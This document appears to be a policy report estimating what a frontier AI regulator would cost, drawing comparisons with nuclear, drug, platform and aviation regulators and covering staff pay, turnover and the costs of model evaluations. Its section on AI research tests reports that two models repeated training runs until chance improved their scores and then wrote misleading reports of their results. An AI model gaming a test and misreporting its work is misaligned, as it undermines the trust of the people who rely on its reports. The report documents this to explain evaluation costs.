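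The NRC has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Two inspectors cost about $1 million a year at the agency's full cost per direct employee. They are a small part of the oversight, since the NRC budgets about $7.2 million for each operating reactor. Two resident inspectors at each of six AI developers would cost $6 million a year on the same basis, compared with $146 million for teams as large as the one US bank examiners had at JPMorgan.

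### Medicines: a fee that is not the cost of a review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will charge $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027 to review a drug application supported by clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. This is 1.7 per cent less than in 2026, although the fee programme's base revenue rose by almost 6 per cent to $1.515 billion. The FDA calculates the fee using a ten-year average of fee-paying applications, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). The fee can therefore fall when companies file more applications, even if each review takes as much work as before.

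Application fees supply 20 per cent of the programme's fee revenue. The FDA raises the other 80 per cent through an annual charge, $442,213 in 2026, on each approved prescription drug. Total fee revenue is therefore about five times application revenue, or $23 million per full-fee application. A review probably costs between $4.6 million and $23 million, because the higher figure also includes work such as advising companies during drug trials and monitoring side effects after approval.

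If the FDA spent all of the base revenue on staff, it could employ about 4,300 people at IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, and Congress funds most of the rest. The FDA aims to review a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, or within six months if the drug has priority.

Drug companies run and pay for clinical trials, which usually cost far more than the FDA's review of the results. UK AISI and CAISI run many of their own tests, so they do some of the work that a drug company would do before applying for approval. An AI regulator could instead copy the FDA and make developers produce the evidence.

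### Online platforms: supervision without prior approval

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services and charges their providers an annual fee. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) put the cost of this fee-funded work at €42.6 million in 2025. The work took about 138 full-time-equivalent staff and covered 24 services at the end of the year, an average of about €1.8 million and nearly six staff per service.

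Half of the money paid for staff. An official or temporary employee cost €237,657 a year, including buildings and IT, while a contract employee cost €126,839. Two-thirds of the team were contract employees, so the average was about €153,000. The other half went mainly to technical contractors, IT systems and help from other EU bodies. In total, the Commission spent about €308,000 per FTE.

This is a better guide to the AI Office's costs than estimates that use American overheads, because the same part of the Commission runs both operations. At €308,000 each, the 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units would cost about €22 million a year, and the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends would cost €49 million. Both figures include contractors and IT, but testing frontier models could require more compute than supervising platforms does.

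In 2025 the European Commission sent platforms more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings and issued seven sets of preliminary findings. It also imposed its first fine under the act, on X, two years after opening proceedings against the company. The €120 million fine was nearly three times the year's fee-funded spending.

The fees cover about 92 per cent of what the Commission spends on the act, and the EU budget pays for the rest. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission charged providers €58.2 million in 2024 for its work in 2025, and capped each provider's fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit. The Commission spent €15.7 million less than it collected, partly because 80 recruits started later than planned. It will take the surplus into account when estimating its costs for 2027.

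Charging a fee also creates legal work. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) reported that an EU court had overturned the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. By March 2026, eleven court cases over the fees were still open, including the appeals in the Meta and TikTok cases. An AI regulator with only a few fee payers should expect at least one of them to challenge the formula.

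Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has a much wider task. According to Ofcom's *Making life safer online*, the Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services and over 130 priority offences. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) records that it investigated nearly 100 services and issued 18 fines in the year to March 2026, its first with full powers.

The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported in 2023 that Ofcom expected its online safety work to cost £169 million up to March 2025. About £56 million of that was spent by March 2023, leaving an average of about £57 million a year for the following two years. Most of this work was preparation, so a year of full enforcement may cost more.

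A small number of large companies now pay the full cost of Ofcom's online safety regulation. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) sets the fees to match the regulator's costs and charges only providers with at least £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue. Providers that earn less than £10 million from British users are exempt. Just over 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first charging year, and Ofcom sent out invoices in October 2026. Before setting the final rate, Ofcom suggested that companies plan for 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. A company with £10 billion of qualifying revenue would pay £2 million to £3 million at those rates.

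### A frontier model reviewed like a reactor

Suppose that reviewing one frontier model took as many staff hours as reviewing a new reactor design. The calculation uses the NRC's figures throughout.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff hours | 90,700 |
| Full-time reviewers for a year (hours divided by 1,481) | 61 |
| Staff cost at $337 an hour | $30.6m |
| Outside contracts | $3.0m |
| **Total for one model** | **$33.6m** |

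Compute would be extra unless the $3 million covered it. If six developers each released two models a year, the reviews would occupy 735 reviewers and cost about $403 million, which is about five times UK AISI's planned budget for 2026/27.

The deadline would affect staffing even more than the number of models would. About 41 people could complete one review in 18 months. To finish it in three months, before the developer's next release, the regulator would need about 245 people on that model alone. Those people would have nothing to review if the developer then delayed its launch.

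Nobody has shown that a model needs 90,700 hours of review. A review that took 8,000 hours, like that of a topical report, would cost $3.2 million and occupy five or six people for a year. Spending on current public testing is closer to this amount. CAISI's extra reports would cost $2.3 million to $4 million each under the 2027 request, and UK AISI's budget is about $5.9 million for each model it tests. Both figures include other work, so the comparison is loose. Still, a review as thorough as the one for a new reactor would cost roughly six to fifteen times what these bodies spend per model or report.

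### What delegation saved and cost at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that American aircraft designs are safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees report to the FAA on whether a design meets its rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that outside people and organisations carried out more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work.

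Delegation keeps public spending on regulation low. In March 2019, Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. He was defending the system and gave round numbers, so the estimate may be high. Even half that amount would be nearly as much as the NRC's entire budget.

American manufacturers generally pay the FAA no fee for certifying an aircraft. Taxes on tickets and fuel fund most of the agency, and general taxation funds the rest. Manufacturers do pay the employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, so much of the cost of certification is not in the FAA's accounts. The European aviation regulator charges manufacturers for certification.

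Elwell was testifying after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people in less than five months. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but important parts of the FAA did not understand the change.

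The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In 2021, the US Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

The House transportation committee's final report (2020) also blamed conflicts of interest. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded reported potential undue pressure.

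American authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The settlement exceeded Elwell's estimate of the cost of a year without delegation, and it covered only part of the losses to Boeing, airlines and victims' families. This doesn't prove that delegation costs more than it saves, because flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work, and the FAA's own engineers might also have missed the fault.

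The inquiries are stronger evidence against delegating when the regulator has too few staff to follow the company's work. In December 2020, Congress kept the delegation system but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and to review manufacturers' assumptions about pilots before delegating critical design work.

If AI developers' employees did 90 per cent of a review as long as the one in the reactor example, 90,700 hours, the regulator would need six full-time reviewers instead of 61, at a cost of about $3 million. Those six would have to decide which tenth of the work to keep and notice if a feature that had looked harmless early on became dangerous later. $3 million would therefore be too little unless the regulator had other experts to call on.

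### How far the comparison applies to AI

Reactor and medicines regulators resemble a frontier AI regulator in several ways. They handle relatively few applications (the FDA's fee revenue implies about 66 full-fee drug applications a year), a wrong decision can kill many people, and their reviewers need enough technical skill to challenge a company that knows its product far better than they do. Because an AI regulator would need similarly skilled staff, the NRC's cost per reviewer is probably more useful to it than the NRC's cost per review.

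A company may sell a drug for years after a ten-month review, but a frontier model could be out of date by the end of a review that long. An AI regulator might save time by reusing its work on earlier models. This saving may be limited, since by the NRC's figures a reactor design that builds on an approved one still takes 53 per cent of the hours needed for a new design.

Developers also change models after release by retraining them, adding tools or altering their safeguards. A reactor operator needs the NRC's permission for many changes to its licence, and an ordinary review takes 5,000 staff hours. If six AI developers each made four changes a year that took as much work to review, the reviews would cost $52 million and need about 81 reviewers. A regulator could avoid much of that expense by reviewing only major changes, but someone would first have to decide which changes were major.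 A mistake in that decision can have serious consequences, as it did with MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The older regulators also have a clearer idea of what a product must achieve to pass. The FDA looks for substantial evidence that a drug works and weighs its benefits against its risks. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, so reviewers can't easily tell when they have done enough testing, and a developer that fails can more easily dispute the result. The hours in the NRC's table are for staff who already know what they are checking for.

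## Pay, recruitment and office space

An AI regulator has to hire from the same small group of engineers and scientists as the companies it oversees, and it can't match what the richest of those companies pay. If it hires slowly or loses people quickly, it gets much less work from its budget than it would with every post filled.

### What public bodies pay

NIST's 2027 request for CAISI includes five AI evaluation scientists, three with a salary of $143,913 and two with $169,279. Another 26 posts, including computer scientists and specialists in offensive hacking, have one of the same two salaries, and three support staff would earn $77,771 each. The average salary for all 34 posts is about $145,500. NIST also has a class of senior scientists who cost about $290,000 each in salary and benefits, but none of the new posts is at that level.

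The UK AI Security Institute has five pay levels, which its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* (deadline 30 September 2026) puts between £65,000 and £145,000.

The AI Office pays staff on two very different scales. The roughly 40 posts it hopes to fill in 2027 are for contract staff, mostly in the highest of four groups, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). A vacancy notice from the European Commission (2025) offered temporary posts in the compliance unit on the better-paid scale for administrators, in grades AD5 to AD12. The salaries in the table for both scales come from the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025), converted at the exchange rates used for the financial regulators.

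| Body and grade | Annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, evaluation scientist, lower grade | $143,913 | $144,000 |
| CAISI, evaluation scientist, higher grade | $169,279 | $169,000 |
| UK AISI, level 3 (lowest advertised) | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$100,000 |
| UK AISI, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $140,000–$153,000 |
| UK AISI, level 7 (highest advertised) | £145,000 | $193,000 |
| AI Office, contract staff, group IV | €53,000–€112,000 | $63,000–$132,000 |
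| AI Office, temporary staff, AD5–AD12 | €74,000–€198,000 | $87,000–$234,000 |

New contract staff start well below the top of their range. The European Defence Agency, another EU body, bases starting grades on experience (*Remuneration*, 2025). If the Commission does the same, a recruit with less than five years' experience would start on about €53,000, and one with 17 years or more on about €77,000.

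The table understates what EU staff receive. A recruit who moves to Brussels from another country with a partner and one child gets at least €17,800 a year in allowances, and EU staff pay little tax. The pay scale also rises each year. Union Syndicale (2026), a staff union, expected the next increase to exceed 3 per cent, backdated to July.

The Commission can pay senior experts well. In 2024 it advertised for a lead scientific adviser at grade AD13. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) estimated the salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month. On the July 2025 scale, that grade starts at €16,523 a month, or about €198,000 a year, more than UK AISI's highest advertised salary. The 2027 recruits' pay is therefore low partly because the Commission chose to use contract posts.

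### The gap with AI companies

Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few have received hundreds of millions of dollars. A $1 million package is about seven times the lower CAISI salary. Paying that much to each of the 29 technical specialists in the 2027 request would cost $29 million, more than the centre's whole requested budget. Much of a company package may be shares, which can fall in value, and not everyone at these companies earns so much. But even a 50 per cent pay rise wouldn't close the gap for a public body.

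Pay at non-profit research institutes is much closer to UK AISI's. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in language model research at £96,000 to £115,000, about the same as levels 4 and 5 at UK AISI. Earlier in the year it offered a security team leader £70,179 to £85,000. The institute does research rather than testing models for developers, and specialist evaluators that compete more directly with AI companies may have to pay more.

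UK AISI also competes for staff with the rest of government. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI in the civil service (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). That maximum is £18,000 more than UK AISI's top pay band for researchers.

Public bodies can instead offer unusual work. UK AISI advertises access to models before their release, freedom to publish and direct influence on government policy. This may attract people who have already earned well in industry or who care strongly about the subject, but it is probably less persuasive to a security specialist with a mortgage and a job offer from an AI developer.

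### From salary to all-in cost

Benefits add 37 per cent to pay in the CAISI request. An evaluation scientist would cost about $197,000 on the lower salary and $232,000 on the higher one. NIST's existing programmes for AI, quantum science and biotechnology have almost the same ratio of benefits to pay, so the 37 per cent figure is probably reliable.

The requested increase comes to about $331,000 per post if all 34 posts are filled for a full year, excluding grants, research contracts and other purchased services. If the equipment is a one-off purchase, the figure falls to $277,000 in later years. Multiplying the average salary by 1.8 to cover overheads, as IFP does, gives $262,000. The two methods give fairly similar results, which suggests that IFP's figure of $350,000 is high for CAISI mainly because IFP assumes a higher salary.

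A British evaluator on £110,000 costs about £143,600 before overheads, or 31 per cent more than their pay. UK AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base pay to the pension. Base pay is £61,620 of the £110,000, and the rest is a technical allowance that doesn't count towards the pension, so the contribution is about £17,900. National Insurance, the British payroll tax, adds about £15,800 at the employer's rate of 15 per cent on earnings above £5,000.

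The rule on base pay also lowers the upper limit on UK AISI's wage bill. If all 250 employees earned £145,000, their pay and pensions would cost about £42 million. Applying the pension rate to the whole salary would give £47 million.

The allowance lets UK AISI pay more than ordinary civil service rates, but it doesn't guarantee that pay keeps up with prices. Level 3 had a base salary of £35,720 and the same total of £65,000 to £75,000 in what seems to be an older advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. The base has since risen by £4,130 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, which adds about £1,200 a year per person to the employer's pension costs without raising total pay.

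The best estimate of the AI Office's cost per employee is €126,839 a year, which is what the Commission spends, including buildings and IT, on each contract employee who supervises online platforms. That is about twice the starting salary of a contract employee with five to 17 years' experience. At that rate, the 40 recruits of 2027 would cost €5.1 million a year. Hiring them as officials or temporary staff would cost €9.5 million, or €4.4 million more. The extra money might be well spent if better pay and longer contracts kept experienced people in the office.

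### Slow hiring and empty posts

The AI Office advertised its first jobs for technology specialists in March 2024. Recruitment was still under way nine months later, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). The office hired 27 technology specialists from two recruitment rounds that year.

Senior posts took even longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in September 2025, as was the post of head of the safety unit. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, and one of the safety unit's early recruits had come from there.

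Recruitment for the 2027 posts is not much quicker. The European Commission asked for applications by 8 September 2026 for jobs that would open over the following year. Candidates must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass a standard test, and even then the Commission doesn't promise them a job. It can also postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU's 2027 budget and its budget for 2028 to 2034. An engineer with a permanent job would have good reason to hesitate, because a first contract lasts one year and the Commission can extend it only to six years in total.

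Requiring EU citizenship seriously restricts hiring because many AI specialists come from outside the EU, and some of the best Europeans have moved to the United States. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Candidates still go through up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and need a criminal record check before they can start.

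The AI Office has grown anyway, though more slowly than it planned. In September 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, but in mid-2026 Pisonero Hernández reported a total of 140 staff, still about 20 short of that goal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation which found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act.

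NIST has more freedom over pay than most American agencies, because it uses broad pay bands instead of the ordinary federal grades and can offer recruitment incentives. NIST doesn't know how well the incentives work. In February 2023 the Government Accountability Office recommended that it track how often it offered and paid them, and three years later NIST still listed the recommendation as unfinished.

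NIST's laboratory programmes had 2,675 posts in 2025 but only 2,218 full-time equivalents (FTE) of work, a shortfall of 17 per cent. The AI programme's shortfall was also 17 per cent. For 2026, NIST planned for a shortfall of only 7 per cent across the laboratories. The 2025 shortfall may have been unusually large because the government was cutting the federal workforce that year, but a budget that assumes 7 per cent is probably optimistic.

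NIST can hire quickly for a political priority. The Commerce Department's inspector general found in 2024 that it had exceeded its hiring goals for the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories. In 2025 the programme used 505 full-time-equivalent staff, paid about $154,000 on average, not much more than CAISI's planned salaries. About a third of the 505 were not permanent full-time staff. The comparison with CAISI is imperfect because a subsidy office can hire many financial and legal staff, who are easier to find than people who can test a frontier model.

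Congress could also limit hiring directly, through the cap on technical experts in the House bill on CAISI. If the cap were too low, the centre could not use a larger appropriation to hire more of these experts and would probably spend it on contractors.

### How turnover raises the cost of the work

When someone leaves, a public body saves their salary until a replacement arrives. But it gets less work done for the same budget, because it still pays for the office, the computers and most of its managers, and the new person takes time to become useful.

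The table shows the effect of staff turnover on a body that would spend $350,000 per evaluator if every post were filled. About $200,000 of this is pay and benefits, in line with the CAISI request, and the body still spends the other $150,000 when a post is empty. In this example, each departure leaves a post vacant for six months, and each new hire does half the normal amount of work for the first six months.

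| Average stay | Posts filled at any time | Work done, compared with a full experienced staff | Cost per full-time evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No departures | 100% | 100% | $350,000 |
| 6 years | 92% | 88% | $378,000 |
| 4 years | 89% | 83% | $393,000 |
| 2 years | 80% | 70% | $443,000 |

Staff could plausibly leave after two years. UK AISI has asked recruits to be available for at least 24 months, though many may stay longer. Contract employees at the AI Office can stay for at most six years unless they move to another type of post.

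If evaluators stayed for an average of two years, a body with 100 evaluator posts would do the work of 70 experienced people. Raising everyone's pay and benefits by 15 per cent would cost $30,000 per filled post. If that persuaded people to stay for four years instead of two, the cost of one experienced evaluator's work would fall from $443,000 to about $425,000, including the raise. Higher pay can therefore save money, but only if it makes people stay much longer.

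NIST reduces the first-year cost of the new CAISI salaries by 25 per cent to account for the time it takes to fill the posts. The reduction doesn't account for the lower output of new staff, or the time that existing evaluators spend interviewing and training them.

### Office rent

Governments plan for different amounts of office space per person. The British government has used a standard of about 8 square metres per full-time employee. An American law from January 2025 measures how full federal offices are by assuming 150 usable square feet (13.9 square metres) per person.

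Rents vary widely between buildings, so the next table assumes round figures of £1,000 per square metre a year in central London and $600 in Washington. It compares rent with pay and benefits, using £143,600 for each British employee and $199,000 for each American one.

| Staff | London rent | London pay and benefits | Washington rent | Washington pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £0.4m | £7.2m | $0.4m | $10m |
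| 150 | £1.2m | £22m | $1.3m | $30m |
| 300 | £2.4m | £43m | $2.5m | $60m |

Rent is about £8,000 per employee in London, or 6 per cent of pay and benefits, and about $8,300 in Washington, or 4 per cent. Property taxes, cleaning and service charges would add to this. Even if they doubled the cost, premises would come to 11 per cent of pay and benefits in London and 8 per cent in Washington.

CAISI's requested increase includes no money for rent because NIST owns its main campus, in Gaithersburg, Maryland. NIST's AI, quantum and biotechnology programmes together pay only $218,000 a year in rent, none of it to the General Services Administration, the federal government's landlord. NIST's buildings have a separate budget, which Gates and Szakal put at $87.8 million in 2027 and which covers work such as repairs to roofs and lifts.

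NIST's operating costs are about $21,000 per employee, more than twice the assumed rent in Washington, partly because they include the laboratories. The 2027 budget request would cut maintenance and repair funding by $42.6 million, which would delay some of the work.

### Secure rooms for classified work

Evaluators who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may need classified information. They can read and discuss it only in an approved room, which American agencies call a sensitive compartmented information facility. Such a room has controlled entry, soundproofing, separate computer networks and sometimes shielding against electronic eavesdropping. An AI regulator may want similar protection for a developer's source code or unreleased model.

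The cost of a secure area depends heavily on the building and the level of protection. If a body with 150 staff built a secure area of 150 square metres at $10,000 per square metre, construction would cost $1.5 million, or $150,000 a year over ten years. Two security officers at $200,000 each would bring the annual cost to $550,000, which is less than 2 per cent of the body's spending on pay and benefits. With the same area per employee and the same unit costs, a body with 50 staff and one officer would spend $250,000 a year, and a body with 300 staff and three officers would spend $900,000. Even if construction cost five times as much, the secure area would cost the body with 150 staff less than 4 per cent of what it spends on pay and benefits.

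Security checks on staff could cost as much as a secure room. UK AISI strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and some of its roles need a higher clearance. If ten American specialists each had to wait three months to begin classified work, their pay and benefits for that time would come to about $500,000. They could do other work while they waited, so the actual loss would be less than that. A small body could borrow a secure room from an intelligence or defence agency, but its staff would still need clearance.

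Office space is therefore a minor cost compared with pay, and saving on it can be a mistake if it makes hiring harder. Transformer quoted Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, as saying that sought-after European AI experts tended to choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. If a London body with 300 staff moved somewhere with half the rent, it would save £1.2 million a year, enough to employ about eight more evaluators before overheads. But if the move also shortened the average stay from four years to two, the body would lose the work of about 40 evaluators.

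## Measured costs of running model evaluations

Besides evaluators' salaries, a public body has to pay for computing, outside specialists and sometimes a laboratory. Published costs range from about $70 for running one AI agent on a short set of tasks to $1.9 million for a single biology trial. The low figures nearly always leave out staff time, so a regulator that budgets from them will probably miss most of the cost.

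### What one evaluation uses

Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities requires experts. For example, to test whether a model can help someone solve problems in work with viruses, virologists have to write questions that a model can't answer by searching the internet, and other virologists have to check them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that one such question set, the Virology Capabilities Test, cost $0.4 million, and that LAB-Bench, which covers biology research more widely, cost $2.9 million. The virology test has 322 questions and LAB-Bench has about 2,400, so each cost roughly $1,200 a question.

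Software can do some of the work of checking test tasks for faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent that does this at an average cost of about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a set of 500. Someone still has to decide whether the faults it reports are real.

Evaluators also need human results to compare with the model's. HCAST is a set of software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that METR published in 2025. Skilled people made 563 attempts at the tasks, which took more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost more than $150,000.

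Staff then buy access to the model or arrange it with the developer, connect the model to a scaffold, and build a sandbox, a computer environment where it can run programs without reaching real systems. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up a single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) could take a person-week before they wrote shared software for the job. A model may fail a task once and succeed the next time, so staff run each task several times.

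Finally, people read the transcripts, which record what the model did. Skipping this step can waste everything spent earlier. Kapoor and colleagues found from transcripts that one scaffold contained examples from the test, and had to discard results they had already paid for.

### The running-cost formula

Once the tasks exist, the cost of running them on one model is:

*Running cost = (tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token) + infrastructure + staff time*

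A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes, including its reasoning, than for those it reads. The next table uses the 2026 prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which are $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The other quantities are assumptions. Staff cost $1,600 a day, which is IFP's $350,000 per employee divided by 220 working days.

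| | Question set | Long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 50 |
| Attempts at each task | 5 | 10 |
| Tokens read per attempt | 1,000 | 20 million |
| Tokens written per attempt | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Model cost per attempt | $0.11 | $20.75 |
| Model cost for all attempts | $260 | $10,400 |
| Infrastructure | Almost nothing | $1,000 |
| Staff time | $3,200 (2 days) | $48,000 (30 days) |
| **Total** | **$3,500** | **$59,400** |

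An agent reads so many tokens because it rereads the whole record of its work at every step. If it takes 200 steps and the record averages 100,000 tokens, it reads 20 million tokens in a single attempt. Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for text that the model has recently read, and adds a small surcharge for storing new text. The example assumes that 95 per cent of the tokens read get the discount. Without the discount, the model cost would be about $52,500 instead of $10,400, so an estimate that ignores it can be five times too high.

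The cost also depends heavily on the model. At the prices listed in *TraceBench* (2026), running the question set would cost about $310 on GPT-5.5, $125 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $13 on MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model.

Staff time makes up more than 90 per cent of the total cost for the question set and about 80 per cent for the agent tasks. Staff spend half of the 30 days for the agent tasks reading 120 of the 500 transcripts, at one hour per transcript. Reading all 500 would cost $100,000.

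Neither total includes the cost of writing the test. At $1,200 each, 500 new questions would cost $600,000, more than 170 times the cost of running them on one model. If the questions stayed informative long enough for the regulator to test 20 models, writing them would still cost $30,000 per model.

### Published costs of agent benchmarks

The most detailed published cost figures are for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. They put the cost at about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, got a similar total of about $46,000 by adding up the costs of 242 runs on the leaderboard, each of one agent on one benchmark. He attributes the difference to runs that the project added after the HAL paper came out.

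A regulator would need to spend more than that for the same coverage. HAL generally ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. The team also left out Claude Opus 4.1 on one set of web-browsing tasks because it would have cost about $20,000, half the cost of all the other runs combined. OpenAI gave the project free credits for testing its models.

HAL's $40,000 covers computing only. The paper has 31 authors, and some of them wrote a system from scratch to run tests on hundreds of cloud machines at once. If each author spent two weeks on the project, their time was worth about $210,000 at half of IFP's cost per employee.

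The cost per attempt also varies widely around the average. By Ndzomga's figures, running one agent on the HAL benchmarks he studied costs a median of roughly $800, but the most expensive run on GAIA alone, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost $2,829. The choice of scaffold also affects cost. On the web-browsing tasks, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their scores differed by only two percentage points.

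Papers on newer benchmarks report similar costs. *Video2World* (2026) tests whether coding agents can turn videos into interactive simulations, and *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to make language models run faster, and in *ResearchGym* (2026), they work on AI research problems. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports what other teams paid to run several software benchmarks. The last two tests in the table also need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models.

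| Test | Design | Published cost | Costs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal, from EarlyEval | Costliest of three models, one attempt at each task | Over $2,200 | Model use |
| Video2World | Nine agents, 222 tasks, one attempt at each | $9,700 | Model use |
| BABA-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 47 tasks, three attempts at each | About $200 | Model use |
| InferenceBench | One agent, 12 runs of two hours | $70–$1,650 | Model use and GPUs |
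| ResearchGym | One run of the whole benchmark | About $660 | Model use and GPUs |

None of these figures includes staff time. The most advanced models account for most of the spending. In Video2World, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 cost about $14 per task each and together made up 63 per cent of the bill, while the cheapest models cost less than $2. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 per task, so a more expensive model isn't always more capable. Running each task five times instead of once would have raised the bill to nearly $50,000.

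The GPUs in InferenceBench cost about $48 for all 12 runs. That is more than two-thirds of the total cost for the cheapest agent but only 3 per cent for the most expensive. In ResearchGym, GPUs cost slightly more than model use.

### Cyber tests and AI research tests

UK AISI's best-known cyber test is a simulated attack on a company's network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack, which has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In the example of long agent tasks, tokens cost about $1 per million on average. At that price, one attempt at the network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens would cost about $100, and ten would cost about $1,000. Reducing the budget to 10 million tokens would save only about $900 over ten attempts.

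Building the simulated network costs far more than running the attempts. Two engineers working on it for three months would cost $175,000 at IFP's figure. Evaluators can reuse the network to test many models, at least until they all complete the attack.

Epoch AI, a research group, has shown that a serious cyber test can be cheap to run. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

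Tests of whether AI can do AI research are more expensive because the model has to run its own experiments. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that each model could use up to 3,000 GPU-hours and used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. GPU time for InferenceBench cost about $2 per GPU-hour if each run used one GPU, and at that price 3,000 GPU-hours would cost about $6,000.

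Even in this test, researchers' time may have cost more than compute. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote misleading reports of the results. So researchers had to check each result themselves. If checking took two people three weeks, their time would cost $48,000, four times the estimated GPU cost for both models.

For larger research tests, computing would cost more than staff. OpenRSI, a research community developing a set of these tests, lists sample tasks that need 5,815 to 20,864 hours of Nvidia H100 GPU time per run. At $2 an hour, a run would cost about $12,000 to $42,000. Ten attempts at the largest task would cost about $417,000, more than IFP's figure for employing an evaluator for a year.

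Comparing AI agents fairly with human researchers adds another expense. METR (2026) proposed adding up the costs of an agent's tokens, the computing for its experiments and human labour, then finding the budget at which people become better value than AI. METR tried this on a contest to train a small language model quickly, where each further 1 per cent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, a regulator paying people to achieve a 10 per cent improvement on a similar problem might spend about $25,000.

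### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can answer virology questions without being much help to a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether AI models helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety and AI training.

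Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the AI group got further through most tasks, so the models may have helped a little.

METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, so the trial cost about $84 per participant per hour in the laboratory. A team of four also worked on the trial for more than a year, and METR does not say whether the $1.9 million includes their pay. At IFP's figure, a year of their time would cost $1.4 million. If the $1.9 million excludes their pay, the trial cost at least $3.3 million.

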